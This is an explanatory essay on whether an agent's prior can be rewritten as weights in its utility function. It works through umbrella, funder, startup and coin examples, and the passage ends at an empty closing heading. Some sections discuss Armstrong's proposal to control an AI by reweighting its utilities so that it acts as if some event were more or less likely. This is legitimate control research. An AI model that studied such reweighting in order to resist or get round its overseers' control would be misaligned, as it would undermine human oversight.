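# Can an agent's prior over possible worlds be rewritten as a weight in its utility function?

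## What do a prior and a utility function each do?

Expected utility theory is the standard account, in economics, statistics and philosophy, of how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. It represents an agent by a probability function and a utility function. The probability function assigns a number between zero and one to each possible world, meaning each way the world might be. The agent's prior is the set of probabilities it has before seeing any evidence. The utility function assigns a number to each result according to how good or bad it would be. The agent ranks its options by multiplying the probability of each possible world by the utility of the option's result in that world, then adding the products for each option.

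*Decision Theory*, by Thoma, traces the idea to letters about gambling between Pascal and Fermat in 1654, where the quantity to maximise was money. Daniel Bernoulli and Gabriel Cramer later replaced money with utility, partly because the same sum matters less to someone who already has plenty. In either version, a choice depends on probability and value only through their product, and many different pairs of numbers have the same product. This raises the question of whether a prior is a separate ingredient in a decision or could be rewritten as a weight on what the agent values.

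### Worlds, acts and outcomes

A world, which economists call a "state", is a complete way things could be. An act is an option open to the agent, and an outcome is what the agent gets when it takes an act in a world. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, defines an act as a function that assigns one outcome to each world, and he sees no point in distinguishing two acts that have the same outcome in every world.

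The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the calculation with a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The example has two worlds and two acts, and the walker's choice doesn't affect the weather.

| | Rain (P = 0.6) | No rain (P = 0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry, encumbered: 5 | dry, encumbered: 5 | 5 |
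| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry, unencumbered: 10 | 4 |

Write P(w) for the prior probability of world w and U(w,a) for the utility of what act a brings about in w. The expected utility of an act is then

EU(a) = Σ P(w) × U(w,a), summed over all worlds w.

Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5, and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

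This arithmetic doesn't determine what the numbers stand for. Many theorists read P as the agent's degree of belief, but the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that one could equally read it as objective chance or as the degree of belief that the evidence warrants. Some writers read it as how much the agent cares about each world. Utility is also open to interpretation and needn't mean pleasure or self-interest. A utility function can represent the preferences of an agent who would rather give money away than spend it on dinners.

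### What evidence changes

Suppose the walker looks out of the window before leaving. Each world splits in two, according to whether the morning sky is clear or cloudy. The prior assigns 0.12 to a clear sky followed by rain, 0.48 to a cloudy sky followed by rain, 0.28 to a clear sky followed by no rain, and 0.12 to a cloudy sky followed by no rain. The walker sees a clear sky.

The agent then conditions by dropping the worlds that the evidence rules out and rescaling the probabilities of the rest so that they add to one. Here it drops the two cloudy worlds, which leaves probabilities of 0.12 and 0.28. Dividing each by their sum, 0.40, gives 0.3 for rain and 0.7 for no rain. Taking the umbrella is still worth 5, but leaving it is now worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, so the agent leaves it at home.

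The walker did not use the utilities to make that update. Getting wet was worth 0 before the walker looked and is still worth 0. The clearest difference between the two functions is probably that evidence changes the probabilities but not the utilities.

The walker could also have planned the night before to take the umbrella if it was cloudy and leave it if it was clear. Savage counts such a plan, or policy, as a single act because it also assigns a consequence to every state. Its expected utility under the original prior is 0.60 × 5 + 0.12 × 0 + 0.28 × 10 = 5.8, which is higher than that of always taking the umbrella (5) or always leaving it (4). A walker who picks the best policy in advance will do the same thing at the door as one who conditions and then chooses. Savage conceded that planning a whole life in this way is "utterly ridiculous", and that nobody could plan even a picnic or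 a game of chess so completely.

### Why utility has no zero and no unit

The utilities in the table are less fixed than the probabilities. Doubling each one and adding 3 turns 0, 5 and 10 into 3, 13 and 23. Taking the umbrella then scores 13 and leaving it scores 11, so taking it is still the better choice. In general, as the Stanford Encyclopedia sets out, replacing U with xU + y, for any positive x and any y, does not change how the options rank. So no outcome has a utility of zero in an absolute sense, and calling one outcome twice as good as another is meaningless. Length is different, because a plank twice as long as another in inches is also twice as long in centimetres.

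The best choice depends on the relative sizes of the differences between outcomes' utilities, as well as on the outcomes' order. The Stanford Encyclopedia keeps the walker's ordering but changes the numbers to 2 for wet, 4 for encumbered and 8 for dry and unencumbered. Taking the umbrella then scores 4 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the advice changes to leaving it. The step from encumbered to unencumbered is now twice the step from wet to encumbered, whereas in the original table the two were equal. Every permitted change of scale preserves these ratios between differences, and Thoma notes that theorists often use them to measure how averse an agent is to risk.

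An agent's ranking of outcomes does not determine such ratios, but its choices under uncertainty can, because they carry more information than the ranking does. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* credits this point to Frank Ramsey, who made it in 1926. It answers the ordinalists, who argued that the ratios have no basis and that theorists should give up numerical utility altogether, which would leave nothing to average. Suppose each version of the walker can choose between a certain encumbered walk and a gamble between getting wet and walking dry with free hands. The walker with utilities 0, 5 and 10 takes the gamble if the chance of the good result is above one half, while the walker with utilities 2, 4 and 8 takes it if the chance is above one third. They rank the three outcomes alike but choose differently when the chance is between one third and one half.

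For a choice between two acts, then, what counts in each world is the difference in utility between them there, or the stake. The gap between two expected utilities is just the stakes weighted by the prior:

EU(a) − EU(b) = Σ P(w) × [U(w,a) − U(w,b)].

In the original table the umbrella is 5 better in rain and 5 worse without it, so the gap is 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1. Adding 100 to both entries in the rain column would leave the gap at 1, because both acts gain the same 60. (An encumbered walk would then be worth more in the rain than out of it, though the outcome has the same description, and some versions of the theory forbid that.)

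### From preferences back to numbers

So far we have derived an agent's choices from its probabilities and utilities. Decision theorists also work in the opposite direction, using representation theorems. A representation theorem establishes that, if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, there exist a probability function and a utility function such that the agent prefers one act to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility.

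The axioms are mostly about consistency. Preferences must be complete, meaning that of any two options the agent prefers one or is indifferent, and transitive, meaning that an agent who prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c. A further axiom is independence, which *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, an online essay, states informally as the requirement that what an agent prefers to happen in one possible world must not depend on what it thinks happens in the others. Without some such condition, one couldn't value each world separately and then take a weighted sum. Savage illustrates his version, the sure-thing principle, with a businessman deciding whether to buy a property before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would, so he should buy without waiting to find out.

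The best-known theorems differ in how much they take as given. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. Their agent ranks lotteries, such as a 40 per cent chance of a banana and a 60 per cent chance of something else, so the probabilities are part of the options and only the utilities remain to be found. Savage assumed neither, and derived both from preferences among acts. To show how a choice can reveal a probability, he imagined a man holding two eggs from his icebox, one brown and one white. Someone offers the man a dollar if the egg he picks turns out to be good, and promises to replace both eggs with good ones whatever happens. If he picks the brown egg, then it is more probable for him that the brown egg is good. The promised replacement ensures that the condition of the eggs affects him only through the dollar. Savage used a choice rather than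 asking the man which egg was more likely to be good because he doubted that the answer need have much to do with how the man behaves. From preferences of this sort Savage derived a unique probability function, though Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, argues that this uniqueness rests on an assumption about utility that no choice can confirm.

### Two funders who make the same grants

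The egg bet works because the prize is the same on either guess, which isn't true of most decisions. *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled*, a short post that began as a forum comment, describes two imaginary billionaires, April and Autumn, who start out funding malaria prevention. Both have considered paying for research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. They both think this research has a 0.001 per cent chance of working and that success would be as good as saving 10 billion lives. The expected value is therefore 100,000 lives, fewer than their money can save through malaria prevention.

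Then both change their minds. April comes to think the research is far more tractable and raises her estimate of its chance of working to 10 per cent, while still valuing success at 10 billion lives. Autumn keeps her estimate at 0.001 per cent but, having accepted moral arguments for giving great weight to the long-run future, now values success at 100 trillion lives. Both now assign the research an expected value of 1 billion lives, so they switch to alignment research and make the same grants from then on. Although April revised a belief and Autumn a value, according to the post "we cannot distinguish between them from behavior alone". Similarly, Bart, an investor in a second example, may buy bonds and avoid stocks either because he dreads losing his retirement fund or because growing up during a financial crash led him to overestimate the chance of a loss.

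As stated, the claim about April and Autumn holds for their grants, but not obviously for their other choices. If a dollar is worth the same to them whether or not alignment research works, April should pay up to $10 for a ticket that pays $100 if it works, and Autumn should pay up to about a tenth of a cent. For Autumn to match April on tickets as well as grants, a dollar would also have to be worth roughly ten thousand times as much to her if the research works as if it doesn't. That would be a strange way to value money, but a consistent one.

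### Two things "reinterpreted" can mean

Someone who says that April's high probability could be reinterpreted as a high valuation may mean only that an agent with the rewritten probabilities and utilities would choose the same act in every situation, which mathematics can settle. Or they may mean that nothing in the agent's mind would differ either, so that there is no further fact about whether April expects the research to work or cares more about the world where it does.

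How much the claim about choices supports the claim about minds depends on what probabilities and utilities are. Thoma distinguishes constructivists from realists. Constructivists treat both functions as convenient ways to represent preferences, and she notes that Savage presents his own theory this way. For a constructivist, two pairs of functions that fit all the same preferences describe the same agent, and it seems to be a mistake to ask which pair is the real one. Realists take utility to be something psychological, usually the strength of a desire, and probability to be a degree of belief. For a realist, April and Autumn are in different states of mind even if they make all the same grants.

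The theorems don't settle which camp is right. To draw conclusions from them about what agents really believe, we need the further premise that anyone whose preferences fit a probability function and a utility function really does have degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this premise the Reality Condition. Critics reply that the same preferences also fit other descriptions, including some on which the agent's degrees of belief break those laws and she does not maximise expected utility. A defender could stipulate that having a belief just is having the right preferences, but then has to explain why the expected-utility description is more useful than its rivals. Or, following a suggestion by the philosopher Lyle Zynda, the defender could say that facts independent of preference fix what someone believes, but then has to say which facts. The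 critics seem to be right that the theorems alone don't establish what agents believe, because they prove that one description fits the preferences without proving that no other does.

The distinction between beliefs and values matters in practice because people treat the two differently once they have told them apart. *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* illustrates this with Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal of Coherent Extrapolated Volition, in which an AI would work out what an idealised humanity prefers, partly by correcting its wrong beliefs while treating its values with much more respect. Such an AI could correct April's 10 per cent but would largely leave Autumn's figure of 100 trillion lives unchanged. One commenter on the essay found the choice of representation uninteresting because it doesn't change behaviour. The essay's author replied that the choice does matter in Yudkowsky's proposal,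 and that if it ought not to, that looks like an argument against the proposal.

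## How is a prior moved into the utility function?

April and Autumn make the same grants because Autumn's probability is ten thousand times smaller than April's and she values success ten thousand times more. The same adjustment works for many worlds at once, with a different factor in each, if we then rescale the probabilities so that they add to one.

### The exchange formula

Choose a positive factor c(w) for each world. Multiply the world's probability by its factor, and divide every utility in that world by the same factor. The products c(w)P(w) won't usually add to one, so divide each of them by their sum, the normalising factor Z = Σ c(w)P(w). The new prior and the new utility function are

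P′(w) = c(w)P(w) / Z and U′(w,a) = U(w,a) / c(w).

The expected utility of an act under the new pair is then

EU′(a) = Σ [c(w)P(w) / Z] × [U(w,a) / c(w)] = (1/Z) × Σ P(w)U(w,a) = EU(a) / Z.

The factor c(w) cancels in each world, leaving the old expected utility divided by Z. Z is positive and the same for every act, so the ranking of acts does not change. This also holds for policies, because a policy is an act.

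For the walker with the umbrella, let the factor be 1 for rain and 0.5 for no rain. The products are 0.6 and 0.2, so Z is 0.8 and the new probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. The utilities for rain stay the same, and the utilities for no rain double.

| | Rain (P′ = 0.75) | No rain (P′ = 0.25) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 10 | 6.25 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 20 | 5 |

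The old scores were 5 and 4, and dividing them by 0.8 gives 6.25 and 5. The new walker is more confident of rain than the old one but has twice as much at stake if the weather stays dry, and the two differences cancel.

In the new table, an encumbered walk is worth 5 in the rain and 10 when it's dry, even though both outcomes have the same description. Economists call this state-dependent utility. Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, uses the same formula to argue that Savage's theorem doesn't reveal what anyone believes. Savage's prior is unique only if we assume that an act with the same outcome in every world also has the same utility in every world, and this assumption can't be tested. Without it, infinitely many priors fit the same preferences, one for each choice of factors.

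### Moving the whole prior

The factors can be as uneven as one likes, so one can use them to flatten the prior completely. With n worlds, all of positive probability, set c(w) = 1/P(w). Each product c(w)P(w) is then 1, Z is n, and every world gets the probability 1/n. The new utility is

U′(w,a) = P(w)U(w,a),

so the whole of the old prior now sits inside the utility function. For the walker, both kinds of weather get a probability of one half. Taking the umbrella is worth 3 in the rain and 2 in the dry, and leaving it is worth 0 and 4. The expected utilities are 2.5 and 2, half of what they were. Someone who saw only the new numbers would describe a walker with no idea whether it will rain, who gives one and a half times as much weight to what happens if it does.

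Setting c(w) = P′(w)/P(w) replaces P with any other prior P′, flat or not, that gives every world a positive probability. Then Z is 1, and each world's utilities are multiplied by P(w)/P′(w). *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) states the result for two worlds, where any belief strictly between 0 and 1 fits the same preferences once the utilities are adjusted to match.

Moving a prior into the utility function can require a large change in the utilities. In an example from *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022), an agent's choices fit a 90 per cent belief in the first of two states if utility has the same scale in both. They fit a 10 per cent belief just as well if the scale in the first state is 81 times that in the second. Lowering the belief from 90 to 10 per cent divides the odds on the first state by 81, from 9 to 1 in favour to 9 to 1 against, so the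 relative scale of utility must rise by the same factor to leave the choices unchanged. *Belief identification by proxy* (2023) divides the probability that fits the choices under equal scales by the agent's actual belief. If the actual belief in the first state is 10 per cent, the ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9 for that state and 0.1/0.9 = 1/9 for the other. The paper interprets each ratio as the utility that comes from the state itself, apart from anything the agent receives there.

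### Adding a constant in each world

Adding 100 to both of the walker's utilities for rain did not change his choice, and such constants can still be added when a prior is moved into the utility function. After dividing the utilities in each world w by c(w), one can add a constant k(w) that differs from world to world. This changes the expected utility of every act by the same amount, Σ P′(w)k(w), so their ranking stays the same. In the table above, for example, subtracting 10 from both entries in the dry column turns them into 0 and 10.

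Before the subtraction, an encumbered walk was worth more on a dry day than on a wet one (10 against 5), and afterwards it is worth less (0 against 5). The subtraction doesn't change the walker's choices, since nothing he does affects the weather. So the factor that replaces a probability measures how much the difference between acts counts in a world, not how good that world is. An agent could therefore give a lot of weight to a world it would hate to be in.

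If the agent has a wide enough range of acts to choose from, its choices determine the products v(w,a) = P(w)U(w,a) up to one positive factor common to all worlds and a separate constant for each world. They don't determine how to split each product into a probability and a utility. Karni gets the first result by applying a theorem of Wakker's to preferences that are complete, transitive and continuous and that satisfy a weaker relative of Savage's sure-thing principle. The result assumes at least three contingencies, which can play the part of worlds. *The shape of incomplete preferences* splits each product by dividing it by whatever probability one has assigned to the state. It notes that scale factors on utility that vary from state to state would have "exactly the same effects as beliefs".

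### Doubling the odds of an event

Stuart Armstrong's *Utility vs Probability* (2015), a post about controlling AI systems, uses the exchange to make an AI behave as if some event X were more likely than the AI believes. Armstrong thought it dangerous to give the AI a false belief, partly because the belief might not be stable. So he left the AI's probabilities alone and changed its utilities so that its choices matched those of an agent with the original utilities and a different prior.

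Take two acts, a and b, and an event X that the AI cannot affect. Let S(X) be the expected stake between the acts if X happens, meaning the expected utility of a minus that of b, and let S(¬X) be the expected stake if X doesn't happen. The expected gain from choosing a over b is

P(X)S(X) + P(¬X)S(¬X).

Now double the odds of X. This means doubling P(X) relative to P(¬X) and rescaling both so that they add to one, which gives an expected gain of

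[2P(X)S(X) + P(¬X)S(¬X)] / Ω, where Ω = 2P(X) + P(¬X).

Alternatively, keep the probabilities and double every utility in the worlds where X happens. The stake there doubles, and the expected gain is

2P(X)S(X) + P(¬X)S(¬X).

The two results differ only in that one is divided by Ω, which is the same for every act. Ω is the normalising factor Z when c(w) is 2 in every X-world and 1 in all other worlds. Halving the utilities in worlds where X doesn't happen would work equally well, since it gives the same utility function on a different scale.

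Let X be a dry day for the walker. The original odds of a dry day are 2 to 3, and doubling them gives 4 to 3, or a probability of 4/7. With the original utilities, leaving the umbrella now scores 40/7, about 5.7, against 5 for taking it, so the walker leaves it at home. If he instead keeps his 40 per cent and doubles the utilities for a dry day, taking the umbrella scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 and leaving it scores 0.4 × 20 = 8, so he again leaves it at home. The gap between the two scores is 5/7 in the first calculation and 1 in the second. The second gap divided by the first is Ω, which here is 1.4.

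Armstrong pointed out that although utility has no absolute zero, it can be doubled relative to any zero, because only the differences in utility between the options have to double. This holds as long as the AI can't change the probability of X. If it can, the choice of zero matters a great deal.

In the comments on *Utility vs Probability*, one reader suspected that the argument would fail with more than two acts. Armstrong answered that it doesn't, because the definition of the new utility function doesn't depend on which acts are available. Another reader asked how changing the utilities could be safe and changing the probabilities dangerous if both changes always lead to the same behaviour. Armstrong admitted that his real reason was that every proposal he had heard for giving an AI false beliefs seemed to fail. He then suggested that anyone who changes the probability of X has to correct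 all the related probabilities, such as the probability of X given Y, whereas a change in utility is automatically consistent.

The reply was that one can raise the probability of X by doubling the probability of each world in which X is true and then rescaling so that the total is 1, which has the same effect as seeing evidence for X. This seems to answer the worry about consistency, because the probability of any combination of events is the sum of the probabilities of the worlds in which it occurs. Probabilities conditional on X don't change, because the probability of every world in which X is true is multiplied by the same factor.

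### Zeros and infinite sums

The proof requires every factor to be positive. A negative factor in one world would preserve the product of probability and utility but make the probability negative. A factor of zero would set the world's probability to zero, and the compensating division of its utilities by zero is undefined.

A finite weight in the utility function also can't make up for a probability of zero. Suppose a third funder is certain that alignment research can't work. However highly she values success, she will never fund the research for its own sake, because zero times any finite number of lives is zero. If the old prior gave a world some chance and something is at stake there, the new prior must therefore give it some chance too.

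Moving from zero to a positive probability is easier. One can assign the world any positive probability and make every act equally good in it, so that it never affects a choice. An agent that rules a world out therefore acts just like one that considers it possible but is indifferent between all acts there. Armstrong's original method uses this equivalence by multiplying utilities by zero in the worlds it is meant to neutralise. He still thought the two agents might differ in safety, because an AI that believes it is in an impossible world seemed to him more dangerous than one that believes it cannot affect the world it is in.

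The normalising factor Z must also be finite. It always is with finitely many worlds, but it can be infinite with infinitely many. A simplicity prior, for example, gives a world less probability the longer its shortest description is. In a simplified version, there is one world for each length n = 1, 2, 3, …, with probability 1/2ⁿ, and these probabilities add to one. To make the prior uniform, we would need c(n) = 2ⁿ. Every product is then 1, so Z is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. Rescaling can't help, because infinitely many equal probabilities add up to infinity if they are positive and to zero if they aren't.

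Karni avoids the problem by requiring the factors to be bounded, which guarantees a finite Z. That is stricter than necessary. The factors c(n) = 1.5ⁿ grow without limit, yet the products are 0.75ⁿ and they add up to 3, so the new prior is a perfectly good one and much flatter than the old. One can flatten it further still, but never completely. (Savage's theory does allow probabilities that are only finitely additive, so that the total over infinitely many worlds can exceed the sum of the individual probabilities. Such a prior can treat all the worlds alike, but only by giving each of them zero, and then an act that improved just one world would be worth nothing.)

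Even where no flat prior exists, the agent's ranking of acts can survive without any prior. Drop the probabilities, count each world once, and score an act by the weighted sum

V(a) = Σ U(n,a) / 2ⁿ.

If the utilities are bounded, the sum is finite and ranks acts exactly as the simplicity prior did. An act that adds 1 to the utility of world 1 alone gains 1/2. An act that adds 1 in every world from the third onwards gains 1/8 + 1/16 + …, or 1/4. The agent therefore prefers improving one simple world to improving infinitely many complicated ones. This preference comes entirely from the weights 1/2ⁿ, which one could call part of the utility function even though there is no uniform probability to pair with them. But if an act is worth 2ⁿ in world n, each term of the sum is 1 and the total is infinite. Moving the weights doesn't fix this problem, because the original expected utility was infinite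 too.

### Why a new prior can't imitate every new utility

Within these limits, any change of prior can be imitated by a change of utility, but the converse is false. A comment under Armstrong's post considers both directions for an agent that sees some evidence and then picks one of two acts. The agent's behaviour across all possible evidence depends on one number per world, the prior probability of the world times the stake there (the difference in utility between the two acts). Rescaling the stakes can therefore imitate a new prior, provided the utilities are free to vary by world. Changing the prior only multiplies each world's number by a positive factor, so it cannot imitate a new utility function that changes the sign of a stake.

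Suppose the walker comes to love the rain, so that getting wet is worth 10 instead of 0. When it rains, taking the umbrella is now 5 worse than leaving it, instead of 5 better. A single decision may not reveal this change, because the original walker would also leave the umbrella at home if he thought the chance of rain was only 10 per cent, since leaving it would score 9 against 5 for taking it. The change shows when each walker must choose between taking the umbrella only if it is raining and never taking it. Whatever chance of rain they assume, as long as it is above zero, the original walker prefers the first policy and the rain-lover prefers the second.

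Sometimes a change of prior also can't reproduce a new utility function even when no stake changes sign. The walker with utilities of 2, 4 and 8 for wet, encumbered and unencumbered has stakes of 2 in the rain and 4 in the dry, where the original walker has 5 and 5. If he only has to decide whether to take the umbrella, he acts exactly like the original walker with the odds of a dry day doubled. Suppose a neighbour then offers a lift, but only if it rains, so that the walker could also be dry and unencumbered in the rain. The steps from wet to encumbered to unencumbered in the rain are 5 and 5 for the original walker, and 2 and 4 for the other. A change of utility can raise or lower the value of each act separately, but a change of prior multiplies all the steps in a world by the same factor, and no single factor turns 5 and 5 into 2 and 4.

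One reader of *Utility vs Probability* worried that exchanging probability for utility would let people describe anyone with different values as pursuing the correct values with false beliefs, and then demand that they correct the "errors". Armstrong replied that this isn't easy, because it would be hard to recast an agent that maximises a complex utility function as one that minimises it "without redefining the entire universe". The sign argument supports him, since the two agents rank every pair of acts in opposite order in every world where the acts differ in utility.

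Redefining the universe is possible, though, if one may add worlds to the list. The comment with the two questions mentions that worlds no observation can tell apart offer a way round the restriction, but it doesn't work out the details. For example, one could split the rainy world into one where the walker's coat is waterproof and one where it leaks, with nothing he observes before choosing telling him which he is in. With the original utilities, leaving the umbrella behind when it rains is worth 10 if the coat is waterproof and 0 if it leaks. He will leave it whenever he thinks the coat is more likely than not to be waterproof, and an onlooker who sees only whether he takes the umbrella can't distinguish him from the man who loves getting wet.

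## Does the exchange survive learning?

A walker with a reweighted prior starts from different probabilities than the original walker, so he draws different conclusions from the same evidence. But if both learn by conditioning, they will always make the same decision about the umbrella, however much they learn.

### Conditioning and reweighting commute

Let E be the set of worlds that the evidence leaves open, and P(E) their total probability. Conditioning leaves the original agent with P(w|E) = P(w)/P(E) for each world in E. The reweighted agent drops the same worlds and rescales in the same way, but starts from P′(w) = c(w)P(w)/Z. The Z cancels in the rescaling, so its new probabilities are

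P′(w|E) = c(w)P(w) / Σ c(w)P(w), with the sum over the worlds in E.

Dividing the top and bottom by P(E) gives

P′(w|E) = c(w)P(w|E) / Z_E, where Z_E = Σ c(w)P(w|E) over the same worlds.

This is the exchange formula again, with the probabilities after the evidence in place of the prior. The factors c(w) on the surviving worlds are the ones the agent started with, and only the normalising factor is new. The utilities are still U(w,a)/c(w), so the factors cancel in each world as before:

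EU′(a|E) = EU(a|E) / Z_E.

Z_E is the same for every act, so the two agents rank their options alike after any evidence. The order of reweighting and conditioning makes no difference.

Take the walker who looks at the sky, with the factors used before, 1 for rain and 0.5 for a dry day.

| | Clear, then rain | Cloudy, then rain | Clear, then dry | Cloudy, then dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prior | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
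| Reweighted prior | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.175 | 0.075 |

After seeing a clear sky, the original walker puts the chance of rain at 30 per cent, and the reweighted walker puts it at 0.15/0.325, or about 46 per cent. The original walker scores taking the umbrella at 5 and leaving it at 7. The reweighted walker's scores are these divided by a Z_E of 0.65, or about 7.7 and 10.8, so both walkers leave the umbrella at home.

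Both walkers accept that a clear sky is 3.5 times as likely before a dry day as before a wet one, so seeing a clear sky multiplies each walker's odds on a dry day by 3.5. The original walker's odds go from 2:3 to 7:3, and the other's go from 1:3 to 7:6. The original walker's odds are twice the other's both before and after the evidence, so the other's doubled utilities for dry days still make up the difference.

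Karni proves a more general version, in which the factors may depend on both the state and the observation. After any observation, reweighting multiplies every act's expected utility by the same number, unless the acts change the probabilities of the states.

Statisticians know the result in another form. Robert and Rousseau (2016), in *Nonparametric Bayesian clay for robust decision bricks*, recall a neglected remark by Herman Rubin that Bayesian decisions depend only on the product of the prior, the likelihood (how probable the data are under each hypothesis) and the loss (utility with its sign reversed). Data enter through the likelihood, so a weight on a hypothesis has the same effect whether it multiplies the prior or the loss. According to *Why the Decision Theoretic Perspective Misrepresents Frequentist Inference* (2012), a statistician can therefore put the weight wherever it makes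 the derivation easier.

Suppose someone estimating a drug's cure rate starts with a uniform prior and sees 7 cures in 10 patients. With squared error as the loss, the best estimate is 8/12. If they weight the squared error in proportion to the true rate, the best estimate rises to 9/13. A colleague who uses unweighted squared error but starts with a prior proportional to the rate also gets 9/13.

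### What information is worth

Since a policy is an act, the two walkers also agree on plans. The plan to take the umbrella only if it is cloudy scores 5.8 under the original numbers and 7.25 under the reweighted ones, which is 5.8 divided by the original Z of 0.8. Z_E is 0.65 after a clear sky and 0.9 after a cloudy one, and these average to the original Z of 0.8 when 40 per cent of mornings are clear.

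Without looking at the sky, both walkers do best to take the umbrella, which gives the original walker 5 and the reweighted one 6.25. Looking is therefore worth 0.8 to the original walker and 1 to the reweighted one. Both would still pay the same maximum price for a weather forecast, because the price has to be reweighted too. Suppose the forecast costs k units of the original utility whatever the weather. For the reweighted walker, that is a cost of k in the rain and 2k in the dry, so his expected cost is 0.75k + 0.25 × 2k = 1.25k. This equals 1 when k is 0.8, which is also the most the original walker would pay. In Karni's treatment, the price of a signal likewise comes out of the payoff inside the utility function, and the most an agent will pay is the price that leaves it indifferent. Reweighting doesn't change that price, because it preserves the agent's whole ranking, including indifference.

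### The startup with a 164 per cent chance

An objection in the discussion under *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* seems to contradict all this. A founder has a 10 per cent chance of making $9 billion, but would feel more comfortable believing that he had a 90 per cent chance of making $1 billion, which has the same expected value. The objection is that if he adopted that belief, he could no longer use evidence properly.

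Suppose a founder gets evidence that is twice as likely if the startup will succeed as if it will fail. If he is realistic, his odds of success go from 1:9 to 2:9, a probability of 2/11 or about 18 per cent. With a payoff of 9, the startup is then worth about 1.64. If he is optimistic, his odds go from 9:1 to 18:1, a probability of about 95 per cent, and with a payoff of 1 the startup is worth only about 0.95. To value it at 1.64, he would need a 164 per cent chance of success, which is impossible.

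(Another commenter protested that nobody values $9 billion nine times as much as $1 billion, since after the first ten million or so the rest is "just points on a scoreboard". That is probably true of money, but the example works just as well if 9 and 1 are utilities.)

The arithmetic is right, but the optimist doesn't need to reach 1.64. The exchange preserves the ranking of options but not necessarily their individual scores, so we have to compare the startup with an alternative. Suppose the founder could instead take a safe job worth x whether or not the startup would have succeeded. Moving from a 10 to a 90 per cent chance of success multiplies the probability of the world where the startup would succeed by 9 and that of the world where it would fail by 1/9. The exchange divides the payoffs in each world by the same factor. The startup's payoff of 9 becomes 1 and its payoff of 0 stays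 at 0, while the job's payoffs become x/9 if the startup would have succeeded and 9x if it would have failed.

| | Startup | Safe job | Indifferent when x is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realist, before the evidence | 0.9 | x | 0.9 |
| Optimist, before the evidence | 0.9 | x | 0.9 |
| Realist, after the evidence | 18/11 | x | 18/11 |
| Optimist, after the evidence | 18/19 | 11x/19 | 18/11 |

The last line comes from (18/19)(x/9) + (1/19)(9x) = 11x/19, which equals 18/19 when x is 18/11. So the two founders turn down the same jobs. The good news barely improves the optimist's view of his startup, but it nearly halves the value he puts on the job. He values the job mostly in the world where the startup fails, and he now thinks that world is about half as likely as before.

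The objection does apply to a founder who adjusts the startup's value but forgets to adjust the job's. If he is offered a job worth 1.2, he compares it with the startup's 0.95 and takes it, when he should have stayed with the startup. He gets no warning of this mistake, because before the evidence arrives a job worth x is still worth x on average after adjustment, so leaving it unadjusted does no harm. Adjusting the job properly is a lot to ask of someone who only wanted to feel better, because he has to value the same salary 81 times as much if his startup would have failed as if it would have succeeded.

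### Armstrong's coin

Stuart Armstrong, who proposed doubling utilities in place of odds, once denied that the two methods are equivalent in general. A critic had argued that an AI whose utilities make it act as if it held a false belief must also act on whatever it would infer from that belief. Armstrong answered that the two methods coincide only if one sets the probability or the utility of an event to zero. In his example, an AI that starts with a prior of 2/3 for a coin landing heads will move closer to 1/2 the more it studies the coin and the physics of the toss. If one instead doubles the AI's reward in worlds where the coin lands heads, it will keep acting as if the chance were 2/3 however much data it collects.

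Both descriptions seem correct, and they are consistent with the proof above because the two changes don't match. The proof shows that a change of prior and the matching change of utility lead to the same choices after any evidence. "A prior of 2/3 for heads" leaves open which worlds have gained probability, since a world is defined by the kind of coin as well as how it lands.

Suppose the coin may be two-headed, fair or two-tailed, each with probability 1/3, so the chance of heads is 1/2. One way to raise this chance to 2/3 is to favour coins that tend to land heads, with a factor of 3/2 for the two-headed coin, 1 for the fair coin and 1/2 for the two-tailed coin. Another is to favour the result itself, with a factor of 2 for every world where the coin lands heads and 1 for the others.

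| | Original prior | Favouring heads-prone coins | Favouring heads results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-headed, lands heads | 1/3 | 1/2 | 4/9 |
| Fair, lands heads | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/9 |
| Fair, lands tails | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/9 |
| Two-tailed, lands tails | 1/3 | 1/6 | 2/9 |
| Chance of heads at first | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Chance of heads once the coin proves fair | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

If the agent then examines the coin and finds a head on one side and a tail on the other, only the two middle rows remain. They are equal in the second column, so the bias towards heads disappears, but in the third column heads is still twice as likely as tails.

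Armstrong's first AI has the prior in the second column, and his second AI has utilities that correspond to the third. But either bias can be placed in the prior or in the utilities. An agent that keeps the original prior and multiplies its utilities by 3/2 if the coin is two-headed and by 1/2 if it is two-tailed will also lose its bias on finding that the coin is fair, because its utilities for a fair coin were never altered. An agent that believes the third column will keep its 2/3 probability of heads however long it studies the coin. It holds the peculiar belief that this particular toss favours heads even if the coin is fair, and only evidence about the toss itself will change that belief.

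So whether a bias fades depends on which worlds carry the extra weight, and the theorem still holds. This also explains Armstrong's exception for zeros. A prior that gives tails no chance must give zero probability to every world where the coin lands tails, whatever kind of coin it is, so no discovery about the coin can raise the probability of tails above zero. The critic later suggested that changing the utilities was more like changing the AI's posterior, its probabilities after the evidence, than its prior. But conditioning doesn't change the factors, so a reweighting of final results appears in both the prior and the posterior.

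### Why keep the two apart?

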